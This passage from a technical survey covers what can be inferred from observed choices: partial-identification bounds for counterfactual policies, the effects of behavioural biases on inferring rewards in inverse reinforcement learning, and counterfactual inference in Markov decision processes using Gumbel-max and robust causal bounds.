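| Revenue subsidy | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 13.5 to 18.0 |
| Fixed-cost subsidy | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 11.0 to 13.7 |
| Entry-cost subsidy | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 | 5.0 to 13.6 |

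Under the limits on profits and entry costs, the revenue subsidy performs best. But the entry-cost subsidy is certain to perform worst only if the scrap value is the same in all market conditions. If the scrap value is higher when export revenues are low, the entry-cost subsidy can do better, because weak exporters leave while strong ones stay.

The confidence intervals in the last column also allow for sampling error, and they overlap. Even with all the assumptions, the sample is too small to establish the full ranking.

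### Letting the taste-shock distribution vary

The ranges so far assume that the taste shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. In the original bus model, the owner replaces an old engine when the taste shocks favour replacing by more than 0.37, which happens 41 per cent of the time. If a replacement costs 1 more, the owner replaces only when the shocks favour it by more than 1.24. The Gumbel assumption implies that this happens 22 per cent of the time, but the owner has never faced that choice.

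The owner's decisions about new engines give some information, because the shocks favour replacing by more than 1.37 in 20 per cent of periods. If these thresholds are right, the answer must lie between 20 and 41 per cent. Only the assumed shape of the distribution narrows it to 22 per cent. The thresholds also depend on that shape, because the analyst used it to convert choice probabilities into values.

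Norets and Tang model choices between two actions without assuming a shape for the distribution of shocks. For each combination of rewards and new choice probabilities, they use linear programming to check whether any distribution could produce both the old choices and the new ones. The 90 mileage states in Rust's model give many more points on the curve than the two in the example, which may be why the assumed shape had little effect on most of the model's predicted choices. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) similarly uses linear programming to predict choices from new sets of options.

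In *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Christensen and Connault (2019) start from the usual distribution and gradually allow others further from it. Within each distance $\delta$, they find the highest and lowest answers among the distributions that still explain the observed choices. A mathematical transformation reduces this search over infinitely many distributions to choosing a few weights, roughly one for each condition that the distribution must satisfy.

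They applied this method to the flat subsidy of 0.9 in the simulated market from the previous section. With Gumbel shocks, the subsidy raises the chance of entry from 93.6 to 95.0 per cent when demand is high, and from 87.5 to 90.3 per cent when it is medium.

At high demand, a $\delta$ of about 0.025 is enough to eliminate the effect. This is roughly the distance between the Gumbel distribution and a copy of it shifted by a quarter of the subsidy. At a $\delta$ of about 0.15, the chance of entry could be as high as 100 per cent. At medium demand, the range reaches its full width at a $\delta$ of about 0.05, and its upper end stays below 100 per cent. At both levels of demand, the subsidy doesn't reduce entry under any distribution that explains the original choices, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

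Christensen and Connault also studied a tax on two firms that might enter the same market. Under normally distributed shocks, the tax cut the chance of a monopoly from 75 to 14 per cent. Across all distributions that fit the data, the chance with the tax lay between 0 and 38 per cent, so the tax cuts it by about half or more.

These ranges leave out some uncertainty. Christensen and Connault fixed the firm's scrap value at 10, while Kalouptsidi and colleagues fixed the distribution of the shocks. An analyst who doubts both assumptions should expect a wider range than either method gives alone. Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe how to let both vary, but doing so makes the computation harder.

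### Choosing between the three approaches

Computing the range first usually makes sense because it requires no new data and can show which missing fact matters most. In the bus example, an analyst who assumes that a new engine costs nothing to run has only one unknown left. A single invoice for a replacement, converted into the model's units, would then replace the range of 16 to 38 per cent with one number.

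Invoices and surveys are often cheaper than observing a second environment, but they help only if they measure what the decision maker cares about. Observing a second environment can be slow and expensive, and a company may have to wait for a change that happens for other reasons. However, it provides evidence from real choices and lets the analyst partly check whether the reward has stayed the same.

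Even if no more evidence is available, a wide range can still help with a decision. Suppose a supplier serves 100 buses like the one in the example and currently sells about 34 engines per period. After the 50 per cent price rise, the analyst's first set of assumptions implies long-run sales of 15 to 30 engines. The supplier can therefore safely cut its stock, whichever model is right.

Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as true. Here, the resulting forecast could be wrong by up to 16 engines. They recommend choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss instead. If a surplus engine costs the supplier as much as a missing one, the supplier should stock about 23, which would be at most 8 too many or too few. If running out costs more, it should stock more. If the analyst can also assume that replacing an old engine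 costs at least as much as replacing a new one, the range narrows to 15 to 20 engines, and a stock of 17 would be off by at most 3.

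## When people do not plan as the model assumes

Most of the methods so far assume that the decision maker knows the true transition probabilities, discounts the future at a constant rate and finds the best policy. An analyst who wrongly assumes this can infer the wrong rewards, even from unlimited data.

Suppose that exercise costs a person 6 today, in time and effort, and brings a benefit tomorrow. The person doesn't exercise. Leaving aside taste shocks and ordinary discounting over a single day, at least three explanations fit:

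- Low benefit: the benefit is worth only 5 to a person who plans consistently, so exercising is worth $5-6=-1$.
- Present bias: the benefit is worth 10, but the person halves every payoff that comes later than today, so exercising is worth $10/2-6=-1$.
- Mistaken belief: the benefit is worth 10 and is certain to come, but the person thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of coming. Exercising again seems to be worth −1.

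Taste shocks would not help to distinguish the explanations, because with Gumbel shocks of unit scale the person would exercise on 27 per cent of days under all three. But the explanations lead to different answers to what-if questions. The table shows how much exercising is worth to the person, who exercises if the number is positive.

| Change | Low benefit | Present bias | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
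| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The person receives 2 on the day they exercise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The person receives 2 the day after | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The person learns that the benefit is certain | −1 | −1 | 4 |

Both payments add a known amount to the rewards. An analyst with the right model of planning can determine the response to such a change from people's choices, but here the response to the later payment depends on whether the person is present-biased.

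Now suppose someone offers the person, a day earlier, a binding commitment to exercise. In the low-benefit case, committing is still worth −1, so the person refuses. In the present-bias case, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so the person halves both, and committing is worth $(10-6)/2=2$. A person who is aware of the bias, whom economists call sophisticated, knows that they will otherwise skip the exercise tomorrow, so they accept. A naive person expects to exercise anyway and would refuse a commitment that cost anything. Accepting is therefore evidence of present bias, but refusing does not rule it out.

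The explanations also have different implications for welfare. Making the person exercise would lower their welfare by 1 in the low-benefit case and, if we count tomorrow's benefit in full, raise it by 4 in the other two cases.

### Why behaviour cannot separate rewards from planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the extreme case of this problem, in which a person's planner can be any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, and the analyst sees only the policy it produces. They prove that any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof simply chooses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

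More data cannot solve this problem, because the proof already assumes that the analyst knows the person's whole policy. Observing the person in a second environment can reveal more about the rewards if the analyst knows how the person plans, but it may not if the person could be planning in any way.

Scientists often deal with competing explanations by choosing the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward. They then describe three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

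- The person cares about nothing, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do in each state and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each program needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines. No other explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward must also produce the policy. A plausible explanation is probably longer, since it also has to describe the person's biases. For example, a full explanation would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for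 wine.

This last step is a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

The argument about reversed rewards does not need the conjecture. If we put a minus sign in front of the true reward and change the true planner to reverse the sign again before using it, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether a person is pursuing what they want or what they most want to avoid.

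How much this matters depends on the what-if question. If only the transition probabilities change, the reversed explanation gives the same forecast of behaviour as the true one but the opposite answer about welfare. An analyst who used the explanation in which the person cares about nothing would predict that the person never responds to changes in their rewards.

### What modest assumptions can add

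People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about rewards and planning will let an analyst infer the rest from data.

Evidence from inside the decision process could also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, and her call fits both. If we could see that her decision procedure used only the cards, we could conclude that she wanted the money. With a human brain, however, we would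 first have to know which signals represent the cards.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested some modest assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people moving around small mazes to reach good squares and avoid bad ones. Some were present-biased, either naive or sophisticated. Others looked only a few steps ahead, and others were overconfident or underconfident that a move would go as intended. An unbiased planner made six types, and a noisy version of each brought the total to twelve.

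The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce each type's planner, assuming that a person plans the same way in similar mazes. In one version, they knew the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes, learned the planner from those and used it to infer the rewards in the rest. In another, they knew none of the rewards but assumed people planned close to optimally. They first trained the network to copy an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and their estimates of the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

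They scored each method by planning a route with the rewards it inferred and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the route earned.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assuming an optimal planner | 67.0% |
| Assuming a noisy optimal planner | 79.7% |
| Learning the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learning the planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learning the planner from scratch | 2.6% |

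Learning the planner did better than assuming one, but only with known rewards or a starting point close to optimal. Using a network also made planning less accurate. For unbiased people who chose without noise, exact planning scored 98.1 per cent, about ten points more than either successful learning method. Exact planning also beat both methods for every biased type without noise, even though it ignored the biases. But it scored less than 9 per cent for unbiased people who chose noisily.

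Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and predicted the simulated people's moves. The method that learned from scratch predicted 72 per cent of the unbiased person's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started close to optimal. It also did better for the biased types without noise. It made these better predictions even though the rewards it inferred were almost useless. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a wrong planner and a wrong reward can together predict behaviour well, even in a new environment.

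A person's bias can even make their choices more informative, if the analyst knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the analyst cannot tell which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the analyst can infer their preference from their choice.

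### Wrong information, wrong options and short records

The analyst can also be wrong about what a person knows or can do. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has closed. An analyst who assumed that the person knew the opening hours might infer that they wanted a walk instead of a drink. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want one of its side effects. Better information about the drug would probably change their behaviour only in the first case.

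An analyst who wrongly thinks that a person could have taken an action will infer that the person dislikes it. Suppose the person in the low-benefit case can exercise only at a gym, which is closed on a random half of days. With taste shocks, they exercise on 13 per cent of all days instead of 27 per cent. An analyst who does not know about the closures would infer that the benefit is worth 4.1 instead of 5. If the cost of exercise then fell by 2, the analyst would predict exercise on 53 per cent of days, but the true figure would be 37 per cent.

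It can even be unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels this reflex as a choice will treat it as evidence of what the pilot wants.

They also simulated an analyst observing Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Each day of delay carries a small penalty, so a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After Alice had waited six days, a model that assumed noisy optimal planning assigned a very high probability to her valuing the finished task less than the effort it required. Even after she finished, the model's estimate of how much she valued finishing was not much higher than at the start. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias, never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about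 the task.

Allowing for a bias helps only if the people being modelled have that bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an analyst who assumed present bias might wrongly infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

Long plans cause a different problem, because many datasets contain only short records of each person. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a website that records someone reading course notes but not the exam they later take or the internship it leads to.

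Even a complete record of someone's behaviour may not be enough to identify their goals. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of days. A model with the right goal but small errors elsewhere could score lower, so choosing the model that fits best could mean choosing the wrong one. If the goal were cancelled, the model in which the person enjoys the work would predict that they carry on working. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on getting the predictions most closely tied to the reward right.

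### Which errors the inference tolerates

Skalse notes that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, so every practical model will contain some error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors do no harm. In its set-up, the analyst assumes one rule linking rewards to behaviour, while the person follows another. The analyst then finds a reward that produces the observed policy under the assumed rule.

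They use two standards for success. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all possible policies in the same order. The table shows which errors each assumed rule tolerates when rewards can take any values.

| Assumed rule | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always taking a best action | No errors | Fails even without errors |
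| Softmax with the ordinary Bellman equation | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best ones are the most likely | Only a wrong noise level |
| Softmax with the soft Bellman equation | No simple description | Only a wrong noise level |

The last row is the standard dynamic discrete choice model, so under the stricter standard that model can be wrong only about the scale of the taste shocks. The middle row allows more errors under the weaker standard, but present bias can violate even its condition. The present-biased person in the exercise example usually skips exercise, although exercising is the best action by their true rewards.

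Skalse and Abate also proved that, if the analyst has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities, none of these rules guarantees even the same best policies. For example, suppose that a person's discount factor is 0.9 but the analyst uses 0.95. Consider a payment of 90 for entering a state, followed by a charge of 100 one period later. The two cancel for the person, because $0.9\times100=90$, so the analyst cannot tell from the person's choices whether their rewards include this scheme. At the analyst's discount factor, the scheme is worth $90-95=-5$. A scheme 100 times as large is still worth nothing to the person, but −500 at the analyst's discount factor. A small error in the discount factor can therefore completely change which policy looks best to the analyst.

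A similar problem arises with transition probabilities if the reward depends on where a move ends. Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to move right is equally likely to land straight ahead or on either diagonal. One reward function gives 1 for all three landings. A second gives −1 for landing straight ahead, and 3 and 1 for the diagonals. Both average 1, so behaviour on this floor cannot distinguish between them. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the first favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

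Under the 2023 theorems, two rewards are either equivalent or not, so small errors count the same as large ones. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most unrelated pairs are close to 0.5. Skalse and Abate show that even a slight error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 for a wide class of rules, including all three in the table.

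They also found that a tiny error in the observed policy can correspond to a completely reversed reward. Someone who very slightly prefers tea behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers coffee. Their measure ignores the size of a preference, so it counts mistaking one for the other as the largest possible error, although the mistake matters little.

These are worst-case results, and facts that restrict the rewards can rule out the worst cases. In the two-state bus example, wrongly assuming a discount factor of zero changed the forecast only slightly, because the replacement invoices ruled out most of the reward schemes that could have made the error much larger.

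### Limited planning and habit

Assuming unlimited planning when people plan less far ahead can also cause only a small error. Suppose that the bus owner looks only one period ahead, as if the garage would close after the next period. With the original costs, the owner replaces 22.0 per cent of new engines and 43.3 per cent of old ones. An analyst who has the invoices but assumes unlimited planning would infer that keeping an engine costs 0.12 if it is new and 1.12 if it is old, instead of 0 and 1. If a replacement then costs 1 more, the analyst predicts that the owner will replace 24.4 per cent of old engines, but the owner actually replaces 23.7 per cent. The error is small because an engine's history no longer matters once it is replaced, so looking further ahead changes little. The error could be much larger for a long course of study whose benefits come only at the end.

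Habit can mean two things. If exercising today makes exercise more pleasant tomorrow, the analyst can include yesterday's choice in the state and use the usual methods, although lasting differences between people can look like this kind of habit. Habit can also mean repeating an old policy without thinking about it. Until something changes, an owner who never reconsiders behaves exactly like one who re-solves the problem every month.

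Suppose that after the price rise the owner has a 10 per cent chance each month of reconsidering, and otherwise keeps the old policy. The chance of replacing an old engine would start near 41 per cent, fall to about 27 per cent after a year and eventually reach 22 per cent. The analyst cannot tell how quickly this would happen using only data from before the price rise, and needs to see how the owner responded to an earlier change.

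### Identifying present bias

Economists usually represent present bias with an extra factor $b$, between 0 and 1, on everything after the present:

$$r_0+b\,(\beta r_1+\beta^2 r_2+\beta^3 r_3+\cdots)$$

When $b$ is 1, this is ordinary discounting. In the exercise example, $b$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* studies sophisticated people. For any values of $b$ and $\beta$, some set of rewards fits their choices perfectly. Two exclusion restrictions usually leave only a few possible pairs of values, but in practice an analyst can estimate only the product $b\beta$ precisely.

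In the exercise example, a person with $b=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ also values tomorrow's benefit of 10 at 5 today, so they skip exercise just as the present-biased person does. A day earlier, however, the present-biased person values the commitment at 2, while this impatient but consistent person values it at $0.5\times(0.5\times10-6)=-0.5$ and refuses it. Exclusion restrictions mostly compare how people weigh the present against the future, so they do not capture this reversal well. The paper therefore suggests using people's willingness to restrict their own future choices as evidence.

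*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) instead uses changes in choice probabilities over time, which can identify $b$, $\beta$ and the rewards for sophisticated people with a known final period.

People who are only partly aware of their bias are harder to model. Fang and Wang (2015) claimed that exclusion restrictions generally identify both factors and the degree of awareness, and many later studies cited this result. Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that the claim has no implications for the model. Its proof relied on having more equations than unknowns, which is not enough for identification. For example, three measurements that all equal $x+y$ give three equations for two unknowns but determine only their sum. The theorem that Fang and Wang used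 also excludes a set of exceptional datasets, and when its conditions hold, every dataset that the model can produce belongs to that set.

The model itself may still be identified. Mahajan and colleagues proved in 2019 that partly naive preferences can be identified in a three-period model under particular exclusion restrictions. They used a model of this kind to study demand for insecticide-treated bed nets.

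### Identifying mistaken beliefs

Unless analysts assume that the decision maker's beliefs about transitions are correct, they have to infer those beliefs as well as the rewards.

A known final period can make this possible. Suppose the bus owner will close the garage after a certain month, when the bus becomes worthless. The garage uses the better oil, but the owner thinks it keeps 70 per cent of new engines new each month instead of 50 per cent. The costs are the same as before, and the discount factor is 0.9.

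In the final month there are no later months to consider, so the log-odds of keeping an engine equal the difference in reward between keeping and replacing it, which is 2.00 for a new engine and 1.00 for an old one. From the replacement probabilities that month, the analyst can also calculate that starting the month with a new engine is worth 0.81 more than starting with an old one.

A month earlier, the log-odds are 1.78 for a new engine and 0.27 for an old one. The owner knows that an old engine stays old if they keep it, so the fall of 0.73 for an old engine is the full difference of 0.81 after discounting, which makes the discount factor 0.73/0.81, or 0.90. For a new engine, the fall is only 0.22, because the owner thinks it might stay new. The owner therefore believes the chance of a new engine ageing is 0.22/0.73, or 30 per cent, while the rate in the records is 50 per cent.

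An analyst who looked only at new engines and assumed the owner's beliefs were correct would have estimated a discount factor of 0.54, mistaking the owner's optimism about the oil for impatience.

This example uses two assumptions similar to those in a 2021 paper by An, Hu and Xiao, described in the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). For problems with a final period, they assume that rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time. For problems without one, they also assume that people have correct beliefs about one of the state variables. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies a related problem, in which people are uncertain about their payoffs and give only limited attention to the available information.

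Firms can also have mistaken beliefs about their rivals. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes a study of how McDonald's and Burger King competed over the number of restaurants they opened in the UK. The researchers used an exclusion restriction to test whether each firm predicted the other's behaviour correctly, and found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. A forecast that assumed correct beliefs would have Burger King respond to what McDonald's was likely to do, instead of what Burger King expected it to do.

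## What would have happened in one past case

So far, what-if answers have been probabilities for a kind of situation, such as how often the bus owner would replace an old engine at a higher price. People also ask what would have happened in a single case. Suppose a doctor gave a patient treatment A and it failed. Treatments A and B each succeed half the time in patients like this one. Would B have worked for this patient?

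A court might have to decide what would have happened in one past case. A malpractice claim requires showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in care, as Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*.

An MDP of these patients contains the two success rates, but those rates are consistent with any answer from 0 to 100 per cent. The table shows three populations in which each treatment succeeds half the time.

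| Who responds | Helped by both | Only by A | Only by B | By neither | Chance that B would have worked after A failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients respond to both | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| The two responses are unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Each patient responds to exactly one | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Other mixtures give every value in between. A trial of any size would find the same success rates in all three populations, because a patient can't be given both treatments at the same moment. Giving B after A has failed would test something different, since the illness may have changed by then.

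### Structural causal models

To answer the question, the analyst needs a structural causal model, which describes how chance produces each outcome. In an MDP, it makes the next state a fixed function of the present state, the action and a hidden noise term $u_t$:

$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t,u_t)$$

The noise stands for everything else that affects the outcome, such as the patient's genes. In the example, the noise is the group the patient belongs to. The analyst works in three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl called abduction, action and prediction.

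1. Infer the hidden noise from what happened. If the two responses are unrelated, A's failure shows that the patient belongs either to the group helped only by B or to the group helped by neither. The two are equally likely.
2. Change the action from A to B, but keep the noise.
3. Predict the outcome. B would have helped one of the two remaining groups, so the answer is 50 per cent.

An ordinary forecast skips the first step and draws new noise.

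The answer depends on the function $F$, and many functions produce the same transition probabilities. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities are 25, 25, 30 and 20 per cent under the action taken and 0, 25, 25 and 50 per cent under the alternative.

One way to produce these outcomes is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval for each outcome, then draw a number and see which interval it falls in. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative action it would have produced outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number would have produced outcome 4. The order does not affect the probabilities, so we cannot infer it from any data.

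### The Gumbel-max model

The switch to outcome 3 is odd, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such switches with an assumption called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome $i$ occurred, and the alternative action changes the probability of each outcome $j$ from $p_j$ to $p'_j$. Under this assumption, the outcome could have been $j$ instead only if

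$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In other words, the alternative action must favour $j$ relative to the outcome that actually occurred. In the four-outcome example, only outcome 4 meets this condition, so the outcome would have been either 2 again or 4.

Stability limits the possible answers but does not always give a single one. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a specific model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model. Each possible next state $j$ gets its own Gumbel draw $g_j$, and the next state is the one with the highest total:

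$$s_{t+1}=\arg\max_j\big\{\log p(j|s_t,a_t)+g_j\big\}$$

Taste shocks determine a choice in the same way, and Oberst and Sontag note that the idea came from research on discrete choice. To answer a question about a past case, the computer draws many sets of Gumbel numbers and keeps those that produce the observed outcome. It then replaces the old probabilities with those for the alternative action and counts how often the kept sets produce each outcome.

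For the patient in the first example, failure and success have the same probabilities under B as under A. The totals therefore do not change, the outcome is failure again, and the chance that B would have worked is 0. If B succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, that chance would be 20 per cent. The success rates alone would be consistent with any chance from 20 to 100 per cent, so the model gives the lowest possible value.

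This happens because, with two treatments and two outcomes, stability implies that the treatment with the higher success rate would help every patient whom the other would help. That might be reasonable for two doses of the same drug, but much less so for a drug and an operation, which could easily help different people. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish their model from any other with the same transition probabilities.

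If we answer the question for every past patient and average the answers, we get the ordinary forecast for the alternative action, whichever causal model we use. The causal model determines only which patients would have done better and which worse, so a correct average is no evidence that the answers for individual patients are right.

Oberst and Sontag used the individual answers to find errors in a treatment policy. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records and learned a new policy from the remaining data. Two standard methods rated the new policy better than the original, although it was worse.

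About 10 per cent of the patients died but, according to the Gumbel-max model, would probably have lived under the new policy. A doctor should check these records first. In one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick recovery only because it had no information about glucose.

### Better sequences of therapy sessions

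Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, used the Gumbel-max model to ask how changing a few decisions could have improved a whole sequence of events. Their data came from a clinical trial in which 77 patients with mild to moderate depression received cognitive behavioural therapy. They left out the four patients who attended fewer than ten sessions. The other 73 had 10 to 20 weekly sessions.

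The state is the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action is the theme the therapist chose for the session from a set of eleven. The reward is higher when symptoms are milder. For each patient, the researchers used the Gumbel-max model to calculate $\tilde p_t(s'|s,a)$, the chance that the patient would have moved from state $s$ to state $s'$ at session $t$ under action $a$, given what actually happened. They then looked for the best sequence of themes that differed from the real one in at most $k$ sessions.

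Their method works backwards from the last session and keeps count of the changes still available. Let $W_t(s,c)$ be the highest expected total reward from session $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$ with $c$ changes left. If $a_t$ is the theme the therapist actually chose, then

$$W_t(s,c)=\max\Big\{r(s,a_t)+\sum_{s'}\tilde p_t(s'|s,a_t)W_{t+1}(s',c),\;\max_{a\neq a_t}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde p_t(s'|s,a)W_{t+1}(s',c-1)\Big]\Big\}$$

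The first option keeps the real theme, and the second uses up one change. When no changes are left, only the first is available.

With up to three changes, the improvement was small for most patients, exceeding 3 per cent for only a fifth. Tsirtsis and colleagues took this as a sign that most therapists had chosen almost the best themes. For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5 per cent. The suggested changes were concentrated in a few sessions, starting when the patient's symptoms began to worsen after an earlier recovery. They mostly replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to become more active. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because cognitive restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

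Her opinion supports the general advice, but it cannot show that this patient would have recovered faster. The transition probabilities are also rough, since at most 1,460 sessions were spread across 55 combinations of severity and theme. Therapists may have chosen themes for reasons not in the records, which would bias the estimates. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that the usefulness of their results depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

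### Bounds that hold for every causal model

An analyst can report the range of answers across all the causal models that fit, instead of choosing one. A direct search is impractical because the noise has to determine a next state for every combination of state and action. With five states and eleven actions, there are $5^{55}$ ways to do this, a number with 39 digits.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the search reduces to simple formulas. Let $p$ be the probability of what actually happened, and $q$ the probability of some outcome under the alternative action. Without further assumptions, the chance that this outcome would have occurred in the past case lies between

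$$\max\Big\{0,\frac{q-(1-p)}{p}\Big\}\quad\text{and}\quad\min\Big\{1,\frac{q}{p}\Big\}$$

The reason is easier to see if we treat the noise as 100 equally likely situations. The observed outcome leaves $100p$ of them possible, and the alternative outcome would occur in $100q$ of the original 100. All $100q$ may still be possible, and at least $100q-100(1-p)$ of them must be, because the observed outcome rules out only $100(1-p)$ situations.

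With $p=q=0.5$, as in the two-treatment example, the range is 0 to 1. If A failed 80 per cent of the time and B succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the range would be 87.5 to 100 per cent. Because A fails so often, its failure would reveal little about the patient, so the answer has to be close to B's usual success rate.

Lally and colleagues narrow the range with two assumptions, stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely under a different action, and that not seeing a possible outcome cannot make it more likely. For the two treatments, monotonicity alone gives a range of 0 to 50 per cent. Stability reduces the answer to 0, so an analyst who doubts stability can drop it and still rule out half the original range.

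Monotonicity also rules out some answers that the Gumbel-max model gives. In one example, the next state could have been 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent, and it was 1. From a different starting state, the next state would be 0 with probability 40 per cent or 2 with probability 60 per cent. Observing state 1 gives no reason to favour either outcome, but the Gumbel-max model changes their probabilities to 35 and 65 per cent. Stability alone allows anything from 0 to 100 per cent for each. Under monotonicity, neither probability can rise, and since they must add up to 100 per cent, they stay at 40 and 60.

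Lally and colleagues tested their bounds on five simulated tasks. For each task, they also computed a robust policy, which has the best worst-case result across all causal models within the bounds. The table compares its worst-case result with that of a policy based on the Gumbel-max model, averaged over 100 past episodes. Each task uses a different reward scale.

| Task | Average width of range, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
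|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fairly predictable | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, very random | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft control | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |

In the two grids, the amount of randomness matters far more than the assumptions, because causal models can differ only slightly when an action almost always has the same result. However, the averages may understate the effect of the assumptions because they leave out outcomes whose upper bound is 0. Stability creates such outcomes, as it does for the two treatments.

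The robust policy was bound to do better in this comparison because it maximises the worst-case result. The gap shows how much worse the Gumbel-max policy can do if its causal model is wrong. The robust policy can do worse by other measures. In one sepsis case that had ended very badly, the Gumbel-max policy gave better results on average across a sample of possible causal models.

All of these calculations use the true transition probabilities, which an analyst would usually have to estimate. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the bounds to cover estimation error. They start with a confidence interval for each transition probability and find the lowest and highest answers across all the probabilities within those intervals and all the causal models consistent with them. If the intervals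 have a 90 per cent chance of containing all the true probabilities, the bounds have at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the true answers, provided that stability and monotonicity hold.

In the fairly predictable grid, they bounded what an optimal policy would have earned in 100 past episodes. The table shows the average bounds.

| Transition probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
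| Estimated from 10,000 episodes | 183 | 398 |
| Estimated from 100,000 episodes | 228 | 392 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 episodes | 241 | 389 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data of this kind brings the bounds closer to 249 and 387, but no amount would narrow them further. The therapy study had records of only 73 patients, so similar bounds there would probably be very wide.

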